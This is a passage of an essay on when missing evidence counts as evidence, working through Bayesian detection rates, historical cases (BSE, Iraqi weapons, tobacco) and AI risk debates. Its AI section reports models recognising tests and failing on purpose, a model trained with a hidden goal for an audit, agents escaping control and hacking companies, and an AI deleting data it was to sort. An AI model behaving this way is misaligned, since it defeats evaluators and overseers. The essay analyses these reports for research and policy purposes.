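P(danger | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that the danger is real and the search misses it. The denominator adds the chance that there is no danger and the search finds none, which gives the total chance of finding nothing.

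Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new products are dangerous, so p is 20%, and that the false-alarm rate f is 5%. A test with a detection rate of 90% misses 20 of the dangerous products and clears 760 of the 800 safe ones, so 20 of the 780 products that pass are dangerous, or about 2.6%. If the detection rate is only 30%, 140 of the 900 products that pass are dangerous, or about 15.6%. If the detection rate is 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, 190 of the 950 products that pass are dangerous. That is 20%, the same share as before the test, so passing it is no evidence that a product is safe.

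| Detection rate | Danger if the test finds nothing | Danger if the test finds something |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 81.8% |
| 30% | 15.6% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

The weak test in the middle row is much more informative when it finds something than when it doesn't. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) show in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* that if danger and safety start out equally likely, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one whenever a test does better than chance and is better at clearing safe things than at catching dangerous ones. They add that many clinical and psychological tests are like this.

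The difference between the rows can also change a decision. An official with a 5% threshold for restraint would allow a product that had passed the 90% test but stop one that had passed only the 30% test.

Repeating a weak test can help. If five independent tests each have a 30% detection rate and all find nothing, the probability of danger falls from 20% to just over 5%. But if all five have the same blind spot, the last four may add almost nothing. For example, fifty studies that each follow patients for one month are a poor way to look for a disease that takes ten years to develop.

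With the formula, we can also see when the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right and when it is wrong. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the slogan is false whenever someone has really searched and the evidence was more likely to turn up if the claim were true than if it were false (d > f). Finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear has visited. If a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, finding none is no evidence at all. Stephens adds that the argument shows only which way belief should move. The change may be very small, and other evidence may outweigh it.

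An obvious weakness of this account is that someone has to supply the numbers. A laboratory can measure a medical test's detection rate by trying the test on patients known to have the disease. A new kind of danger may have no known cases on which to try the search, so it is more honest to give a range for d. If p is 20%, f is 5% and d is known only to lie between 30% and 90%, the probability of danger after a clean result is between 2.6% and 15.6%. Two people who disagree about p will also get different answers, even if they agree on d, f and the result of the search.

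### Experiments on how people judge these arguments

Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 experiment compared arguments such as "this drug is toxic because a toxic effect was observed" with "this drug is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed". People found the positive arguments more convincing. They also gave more weight to fifty tests than to one, and were more convinced when the character hearing the argument was already inclined to believe the conclusion. These results fit the Bayesian account, but the experiment covered only two topics.

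Hahn and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments. In one, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues about privatising public transport, cloning, environmental law and language learning, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Positive arguments scored 4.53 on average and negative ones 4.27. Arguments heard by a character who was already "fairly convinced" scored 4.47, against 4.32 when the character only "sort of" believed the claim. The source made a far bigger difference. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, scored 5.58, and those from an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television street interview, scored 3.21. The experiment is weaker evidence about arguments from missing evidence than it seems, because in some of the negative dialogues somebody reported that a policy was *not* beneficial, which isn't the same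 as finding no evidence that it was.

The other experiment tested the form of the ghost argument, in which someone concludes that a thing exists because there is no evidence against it. Hahn and colleagues use a staff picnic to show why this can be reasonable. The fact that Smith hasn't said he's not coming is weak evidence that he'll come if nobody has replied, but strong evidence if everybody has. They gave 72 undergraduates arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, a train timetable and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. Arguments of the ghost form averaged 3.36 out of 10. In the library case, people were more willing to believe that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't say it was absent (6.16) than that it was absent because the catalogue didn't say it was there (4.0).

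These ratings show that people respond to roughly the right factors, but whether they *should* respond to these depends on the probability theory.

Hahn and colleagues also reject the common explanation that the ghost argument is bad because it shifts the burden of proof. Someone who offers a good reason for a claim has met the burden, and missing evidence is sometimes a good reason. So we can't say the ghost argument shifts the burden unless we have already judged it weak, and its weakness is what we were trying to explain. In their view, the argument is weak because no test we have would be likely to detect ghosts if they existed, and because ghosts are improbable to begin with. This seems right about what to believe, but burdens of proof can still be needed for deciding what to do.

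### No proof of harm and no proof of safety

Tuzet's two arguments about implants depend on different searches, although they look symmetrical. The strength of "no proof of harm, so safe" depends on how likely researchers were to find harm if there was any, while the strength of "no proof of safety, so unsafe" depends on how likely they were to prove safety if the implants were safe.

Proof of safety is often hard to get even for safe products. CAUL OER Collective's *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance* gives the example of a medicine that has been in use for only ten years. Nobody can prove conclusively that it has no long-term side effects, however harmless it is. Suppose that 10% of safe products and 1% of dangerous ones get such proof. If the prior probability of danger is 20%, learning that a product has no proof of safety raises it only to 21.6%.

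The result changes if proof is easy to get. Suppose that 95% of safe products obtain a certificate when their makers apply, but only 10% of dangerous products do. If a maker has applied and failed, the probability that its product is dangerous rises from 20% to about 82%. So neither argument is stronger by default, and anyone making either one has to say how often a safe product would lack the proof in question.

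People may be right to reply that a product without proof of safety should be treated as dangerous, but they can treat it that way without believing that it is. In Walton's example, people at a firing range sensibly treat every gun as loaded unless they know otherwise. Walton says they infer that the gun is loaded. Hinton objects that they infer only that it might be loaded, and act accordingly. Even someone who remembers taking out all the bullets won't point the gun at a friend.

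Tuzet makes a similar distinction in law between what is plausibly true and what a court should treat as true. A regulator can likewise keep a pesticide off the market until its maker supplies evidence of safety, even if the regulator thinks the pesticide is probably harmless. It would be a mistake to then cite the regulator's decision as evidence that the pesticide is poisonous.

### British beef, 1986–1996

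Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease, appeared in British cattle in November 1986. For the next ten years, according to the BSE Inquiry, the government told people that beef was safe to eat and that there was no evidence humans could catch BSE. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that ten young people had contracted a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, and that BSE was probably the cause. By September 2000 there had been over 80 cases of the new variant.

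The statement that there was no evidence was true for most of that time. But scientists already knew when BSE appeared that diseases of this type can take decades to produce symptoms. In 1990, a search for human cases would have found almost none even if people were already infected, so the absence of cases should have barely changed anyone's estimate of the danger.

There was a much better argument from missing evidence about scrapie, a similar disease in sheep. In 1987, as Cummings recounts, Brown and colleagues completed a 15-year study of CJD in France and a review of the world literature, and found no sign that scrapie infected humans. This long, thorough search supported their conclusion that humans don't catch scrapie. Risk assessors then reasoned that BSE resembled scrapie and so wouldn't infect humans either. The assurances about beef relied on this analogy, which was much less secure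 than the finding about scrapie.

In May 1990 a government advisory committee held an emergency meeting because a domestic cat had developed a spongiform brain disease. The case gave reason to doubt the analogy between BSE and scrapie, since it suggested that BSE might infect species that scrapie had not. The committee still called the risk from beef "minute" and advised that everyone could eat it. In January 1994 the Chief Medical Officer, Kenneth Calman, said that there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused CJD. In October 1995 he still said that beef was safe, but he said more cautiously that there was "currently" no scientific evidence of a link and that monitoring had to continue for years because CJD has a long incubation period.

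The deaths alone don't prove that the officials reasoned badly, but anyone could have objected in 1990 that it was too early for the evidence to exist. An accurate statement would have added that nobody expected to see human cases yet, even if beef was dangerous.

### Iraqi weapons, 2002–2003

On 6 June 2002 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, used the slogan about absence of evidence when discussing weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens takes him to be commenting on United Nations inspectors' failure to find any, and replies that a failed search is evidence of absence. Rumsfeld's remark is more defensible than this reply suggests, because the inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 and didn't return until November 2002. When he spoke, nobody had searched on the ground for over three years, so the lack of recent discoveries was weak evidence of absence.

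By March 2003 the inspectors had been back in Iraq for more than three months. That month Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. This was a substantial reason to doubt that there was one, because a nuclear programme needs large facilities and specialised equipment, which are hard to hide from inspectors. Stocks of chemical or biological weapons are easier to hide, so an unsuccessful search for those was weaker evidence that they didn't exist.

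Supporters of an invasion also argued from missing evidence. They inferred that Iraq still had its old chemical weapons because it had failed to prove that it had destroyed them. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons, warned the Security Council in February 2003 not to conclude that weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for, though he didn't rule out that they did. The Council had put the burden on Iraq to account for its weapons, so Iraq's failure to do so was a reason to say that it hadn't complied. But to infer that the weapons still existed, supporters of an invasion also had to show that Iraq could probably have proved their destruction if it had destroyed them.

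Another reply was that Iraq was hiding its weapons. This is a fair undercutting defeater, like the friend who covers up bear tracks, because hiding the weapons lowers the detection rate. But it needs evidence of its own. A person who takes every empty warehouse as further proof of concealment no longer lets anything count against the claim. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up after the invasion to look for the weapons, reported that Iraq had had no significant stockpiles when the war began.

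### Cigarettes and lung cancer

In January 1954 American tobacco companies published a newspaper advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, which said there was "no proof" that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. Research had already linked the two, whereas British officials in the early years of BSE were describing a search that had found nothing. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had studied 649 men who had lung cancer and 649 male patients who didn't. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the other patients.

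The companies' argument therefore depended on the standard of proof. In 1954 a careful scientist could still ask whether smokers differed from non-smokers in some other way that explained the cancers. That was a reason to want more research, but not a reason to think cigarettes were safe. By 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee had reviewed a much larger body of research and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The companies kept calling the link unproven for decades, without saying what evidence would have been enough.

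## What missing evidence shows about AI danger, safety and scaling

People on every side of the AI debate argue from missing evidence. Opponents of regulation say nobody has shown that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and supporters of a pause say nobody has shown that the most powerful systems will be safe. Companies test their models and report that they found nothing dangerous. Some people expect that AI won't do something because it hasn't done it yet, while others expect scaling to keep working because it hasn't stopped working so far. The critical questions about the search, its chance of detecting something and the standard of evidence apply to all these arguments, but which question matters most depends on the argument.

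### Regulating without a reliable probability

The crudest argument against regulation is that AI has never caused a catastrophe, so there is no evidence that it will. This argument fails because, even if AI were going to cause human extinction in 2035, nobody would have seen it happen by 2026.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a much better argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that hard evidence of an existential risk might come too late. But they say governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a probability that nobody can justify to the public, and they think nobody can justify any of the published estimates.

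Nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened, so forecasters can't estimate its probability from past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Even among the experts, a quarter gave estimates of 0.25% or lower and a quarter gave 12% or higher.

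Track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousand-fold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. In later results from the tournament, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was too small to be statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. So their accuracy gives little reason to trust one group's extinction estimate over another's.

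All this undercuts the estimates without showing that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. That is reasonable, but we can't tell from it how large the bias is. In a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty counts against both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions on AI would probably increase it.

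The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments already regulate dangers they can't quantify precisely, such as pandemics. He also thinks the estimates have some basis, because parts of the risk have precedents. AI already surpasses people at chess and Go, which is some evidence about whether it will surpass them at most things. Existing systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal, such as one that deleted all the data it was supposed to sort. Humans and invasive animals have driven many less capable species to extinction. Tokson suggests estimating a probability for each part of the risk and multiplying them.

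Estimates made this way aren't arbitrary, but they can be very imprecise. If a careful person can say only that each of the three probabilities lies between 20% and 80%, the risk could be anywhere from 0.8% to 51.2%. Tokson also says a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. He seems to mean a large 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the share ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording.

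So Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about the numbers, and Tokson is right that regulation needn't wait for better ones. The critical question that decides this argument is what standard of evidence to apply, and the answer should depend on how burdensome the policy would be. A rule that makes companies report serious accidents imposes little burden. If it is worth having whenever the risk is above 0.5%, it is worth having at either end of the range. A long worldwide halt would be far more burdensome. If it is worthwhile only when the risk is above 20%, the range doesn't show whether to adopt it, and people need another way to decide, such as the maximin rule that Tokson favours. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, so they may disagree with Tokson less about light measures than about burdensome ones.

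The evidence has also changed since 2024. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped control inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies. These incidents are evidence about how often people lose control of AI systems, but much weaker evidence about whether losing control would kill everyone.

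Anyone who counts AI incidents as evidence of danger must accept that a year without them would be some evidence of safety, though perhaps only slight. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse people who predict extinction of making claims that no evidence could refute. The accusation is fair against someone who cites bad behaviour by today's models but dismisses good behaviour as irrelevant. It is less fair against someone who thinks neither means much because the danger will come from far stronger systems, though that person needs some other reason to expect danger.

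### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2025, researchers argued about what it would mean for AI policy to be "evidence-based". Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agreed that policymakers need evidence, but warned that too high a standard would lead them to systematically neglect some risks. They pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had called for more evidence to delay regulation. They argued that AI regulation should first aim to find out more about the risks, and listed fifteen goals for rules that would do this.

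Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, wanted scientific understanding to guide policy and also wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence. They supported measures including testing before release, more openness about companies' safety practices and protection for outside researchers. The two papers differ more in emphasis than in recommendations. Casper and colleagues worry mainly about governments that wait too long, while Bommasani and colleagues worry mainly about policies that respond to hype.

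The International AI Safety Report calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt rules that prove useless or harmful if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. Rules that produce evidence make the dilemma easier because they are useful whether the risk is large or small. They don't remove it, since research takes time and companies keep releasing stronger models meanwhile.

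They also make searches more thorough, and thoroughness is the most important critical question here. When people outside the companies say there is "no evidence" of a danger, they may mean only that nobody outside has been able to look. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, say that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it difficult or impossible to check what companies say about their own safety. Published research has a related weakness. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. This was a pilot study in which one person judged all the papers. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%, which would still leave most such claims without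 one.

### Unproved and unsafe

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI systems smarter than humans. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says the figure isn't precise. It reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He concludes that people must act anyway and pause AI development now.

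A reader could easily turn this into the bad argument that superintelligence is dangerous because nobody can show it would be safe. Irving's case is better than that, but open disputes alone can't justify the figure of 50%. Someone with no idea whether humanity will survive AI might put the chance at 50%. Someone equally unsure about the four survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe might give each a 50% chance, and would then put the chance of destruction, which requires all four to fail, at only 6.25%. The number someone reaches from ignorance depends on how they divide up the possibilities, so any particular number needs reasons behind it.

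Irving gave some of his reasons in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. The leading companies plan to train good character into their models, use models to help supervise models, and monitor them closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways, and he expects a big change once models become better than the people supervising them.

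Irving also gives an example of good behaviour that didn't carry over to a new task. Around 2022, a team at the AI company DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it still answered the questions inoffensively but readily wrote horrible racist poems. This counts for more than the lack of a proof, because it is a positive reason to doubt that good behaviour will extend to new situations. But it is only one anecdote about an old model, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better.

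The critical question about detection is whether we would have a proof of safety by now if the companies' methods were safe. At present we almost certainly would not, so the lack of one shows little. Suppose someone assigns a 30% probability to a method being dangerous, and researchers could give a convincing safety argument for 2% of safe methods and no dangerous ones. Learning that the method has no such argument would raise the probability of danger only to 30.4%. If the science improved until researchers could give one for 80% of safe methods, the lack of one would raise it to about 68%. Missing proof could therefore become a serious warning sign in future, though it is a weak one now. Irving's new research organisation, Resolution, also hopes for negative results, such as a demonstration that a method meets a fundamental obstacle, which would be direct evidence against that method.

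A lack of proof can still be a good reason to do something. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed to join the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be and the stakes were so high. Navaie goes further and recommends examining every safety claim about alignment as though it were false. This is a sensible rule for reviewers, like treating every gun as loaded, but following it doesn't show that the claims are false. Irving's pause is a much bigger step than either, so he also has to compare its drawbacks with its benefits. He acknowledges that a pause would mean giving up some of what stronger models could do.

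### Tests that find no dangerous capability

When a company's testers look for a dangerous capability and don't find it, the company may conclude that the model doesn't have it. The most important question here is whether the tests would have detected the capability if the model had it.

Testers are more likely to discover what a model can do if they use elicitation, which means trying to get its best performance. A model may fail at a task because nobody gave it clear instructions, suitable software or enough time. It may also have learnt to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal doesn't show what the model could do if someone got round it, so testers often use a version without refusals. Testers may also make too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success is only 18% in ten independent attempts, but 87% in a hundred. Outsiders who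 get hold of a model may make far more attempts than the testers did, and they may find better methods later.

Some models can also recognise a test. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model that does this might even fail on purpose at a task it can do.

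The earlier test, with a 90% detection rate, left a 2.6% chance of danger after a clean result. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do, the detection rate falls to 45% and the chance of danger after a pass rises to 12.6%. If they recognise it 90% of the time, the chance is 19.3%, barely below the 20% before the test. Recognising the test doesn't change a harmless model's results, because it behaves the same way whether or not it knows it is being tested.

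Navaie suggests that passing a safety test may be evidence of deception. This would be true only if deceptive models passed more often than safe ones, which could happen if safe models sometimes made innocent mistakes and deceptive ones carefully avoided them. Usually, though, a model's ability to recognize the test at most makes a pass worthless as evidence. A critic who treats every pass as a sign of danger reasons like someone who takes an empty warehouse as proof that the weapons are hidden.

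Researchers can check a test's detection rate by trying it on a model they have deliberately made untrustworthy. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which couldn't see the model's internals or training data, did not. This suggests that access makes a search much more powerful, although four teams is a very small sample, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

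Even a test that no model recognises can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in 1,000 similar cases. If people use the model ten million times a day, that rate still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. Ruling out a failure that happens once in a million uses, with the same confidence, would take about three million clean trials that resemble real use. To assess the risk of rare disasters, testers therefore also need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works.

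### Safeguards when a company cannot rule out danger

Sometimes tests neither find a danger nor rule it out. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, mainly against people who might use it to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company said it hadn't determined that the model was capable enough to require these safeguards, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

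OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and added the safeguards its rules required for such systems.

In both cases the company put the burden of proof on the claim that its model was safe enough to release without extra protection. The decisions are weak indirect evidence that the models could help people make weapons, because companies seldom add costs and restrictions for no reason, and the test results had presumably become less reassuring. It would be a mistake to cite the decisions as findings that the models had this ability.

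The question about standards decides these cases. Blocking some requests does a company and its honest users some harm, but very little compared with a biological attack, so even a small probability that the model could help an attacker justifies blocking them. The same probability might not justify withholding the model, because that would also deprive people of its benefits. A critic of the companies could reply that the safeguards might fail. A company would then need evidence about how well they work, which its failure to rule out a danger doesn't provide.

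### Expecting AI not to do what it has not done

Lately, the fact that AI has never done something has been a poor reason to think it won't do it soon, at least where abilities are concerned. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over eighteen months. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most other forecasters. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

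AI's performance on paid work has jumped similarly. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Anyone who inferred from the first score that AI would long remain useless for such work would have been wrong.

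Todd says he had misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. On that scale, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings in a little over a year. The same curve can't continue for long, because one more doubling would take the score to about 83%, and a second would take it past 100%.

Other forecasts from the same period did well. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than the simple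 assumption that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly.

So the argument can be reasonable when change is slow. It depends on whether there would already be signs if AI were going to do this soon. There were signs with FrontierMath, where the best score had already jumped from 2% to 24% when forecasters made their predictions for 2025. A single low score, like the first result on the Remote Labor Index, can't show whether there is a barrier or whether fast progress is just beginning. If several generations of much larger models had all scored about 2.5%, that would have been much better evidence of a barrier, though only for those methods and not for every method somebody might invent.

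Fable 5.2 still fails nearly 59% of the projects. That is good evidence that it can't replace most freelancers today, but we can infer little from it about the models of 2028.

### Expecting scaling to continue

The opposite argument is that since scaling hasn't stopped, it will continue. This too is an argument from missing evidence, because it infers from the lack of a visible limit that no limit is near. In early 2025, Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: bigger initial training runs, training by trial and error, letting models think for longer, and better software for agents. All four have kept working so far, which gives the argument some support. Anyone who was confident that progress would stall by 2026 should reconsider, and should probably give more weight to people who expected fast progress.

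But the wrong forecasts share a cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to many. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last or whether progress would slow to its earlier pace. The faster trend lasted, so forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low. If progress had slowed, many of them might have been too high.

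A record of past success also supports short predictions better than long ones. Suppose a trend has held for six years and we know nothing else about it. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 7/8 chance, or about 88%, of lasting another year, but a 7/17 chance, or about 41%, of lasting ten more. We know more than this about AI, so these figures shouldn't be taken as real forecasts, but any extrapolation gets weaker as it reaches further ahead.

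The lack of signs that scaling is about to stop is evidence that it will continue only if such signs would appear beforehand, and that depends on what would stop it. If each increase in computing power were bringing smaller gains, benchmark scores would probably show it, so the lack of such a slowdown is evidence that this limit isn't close. A sudden loss of funding, however, might not show up in the scores beforehand. wolajacy argues that recent progress looks exponential mainly because investment has grown so quickly, and that investors are easily frightened. If they withdrew, progress would depend only on improvements in computer chips, which are slower.

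wolajacy may underestimate better algorithms, and AI that helps with AI research could make up for some of the lost money. But spending can't grow at its recent pace for ever. If companies spent $500 billion in one year and tripled it every year, after five years they would be spending about as much as the whole world economy now produces. Good scores in 2026 show that the limits on money, electricity and chips hadn't stopped progress by then, but not how far away those limits are. Someone who wants to know whether scaling will last until 2030 would learn more from chip orders, power station plans and the gain from each extra dollar than from another year of good scores.

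## How to test a precautionary argument

Even a careful search can leave people unsure how big a danger is, and they may have to act before they can learn more. Precautionary arguments are about what to do in the meantime, and they appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that differ greatly in how much they require.

### Three versions of the principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle requires very little. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, they should not put off cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because the science is uncertain. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions at all still complies, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty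 as their reason.

A stronger version came out of the 1998 Wingspread Conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to define the principle. In a statement quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they called for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect. They also placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, so a manufacturer would have to show that its product is safe.

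The strictest versions of the precautionary principle require a ban. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives the example of a rule that forbids any activity that might lead to irreversible harm.

People sometimes defend the Rio version of the precautionary principle, which few would reject, and then conclude that governments should ban something. Only a much stricter version supports that conclusion. Someone can agree that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing and still think a warning label would be enough.

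The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the mild version trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. But tobacco companies spent decades calling the link between smoking and cancer unproven. Steel adds that the mild version limits how governments may decide. If an agency's method for comparing costs and benefits needs probabilities that nobody can supply, the agency has to use another method instead of waiting.

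### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the precautionary principle has the same structure. A damage condition describes the harm an activity might do. A knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. If both conditions hold, the principle recommends a remedy.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe an American dispute of the late 1970s that fits this structure well. It was about nitrites, which meat producers use to cure bacon and ham. The argument for a ban went roughly like this:

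- Damage: people who eat cured meat could get cancer.
- Knowledge: scientists had found that nitrites react in the body to form nitrosamines, which are known to cause cancer.
- Remedy: ban nitrites.

Someone could accept the damage and knowledge conditions and still reject the remedy. Nitrites also stop the growth of the bacterium that causes botulism, a rare but often fatal kind of food poisoning, and nobody had found a single substitute that did everything nitrites do. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead told producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical to hinder the harmful reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines.

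Turner and Hartzell complain that the phrase "precautionary measure" covers very different remedies. People can give up an activity, make the harm less likely, limit the damage, or arrange in advance to repair it. An argument that calls only for "precaution" leaves this choice open, though it is often what people most disagree about.

Deciding how much knowledge to require is even harder. Manson criticises versions of the principle that require only that a catastrophe be possible, and compares them to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended Christian belief as protection against eternal suffering. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, a precaution could always lead to a catastrophe itself. Turner and Hartzell warn of the opposite mistake of requiring so much evidence that the principle no longer applies when science is uncertain.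 Steel's preferred version requires a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity could cause the harm. The case against nitrites met that requirement because chemists could describe the reaction.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

One way to make the principle precise is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with an example in which anyone who picks option A will either receive $100 or get shot, and anyone who picks option B will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. The maximin choice is B, because getting shot is worse than getting a slap on the wrist.

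B seems the sensible choice partly because Gardiner's example gives no probabilities. If A had a 99.99999% chance of paying $100, and B had a 99.99999% chance of ending in a slap, A might be better. The example therefore assumes Knightian uncertainty, in which people can name the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

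Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin for every decision. He adopts three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, and adds that the threat must be credible:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little for anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
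- The threat is realistic enough to take seriously.

If there really is somebody with a gun, the choice between A and B meets all four conditions, since most people care little about an extra $50 compared with their lives. But for someone who needed the full $100 to buy life-saving medicine, the second condition would fail and B would no longer be the obvious choice.

Maximin also has a rival that needs no probabilities, called minimax regret. It looks at how far each option could leave people short of the best result they could have had, and selects the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compares the two rules with the example of a dying lake. Some scientists think adding iron acetate would save the lake, others that it will recover anyway, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. Losing the lake counts as −12, and the harm iron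 acetate would do to animals drinking the water counts as −5.

| | Iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Someone who follows maximin would do nothing, because the worst result is then −12, compared with −17 if they add the iron acetate. Someone who follows minimax regret would add it, because they would then end up at most 5 short of the best available result, while doing nothing could leave them 7 short. So two people can both appeal to precaution and recommend opposite things, and each needs to explain why their rule is the right one for this lake.

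### Sunstein's objections to maximin

In 2024, Sunstein defended a limited use of maximin under Knightian uncertainty and discussed four objections to it, starting with the one he considered weakest.

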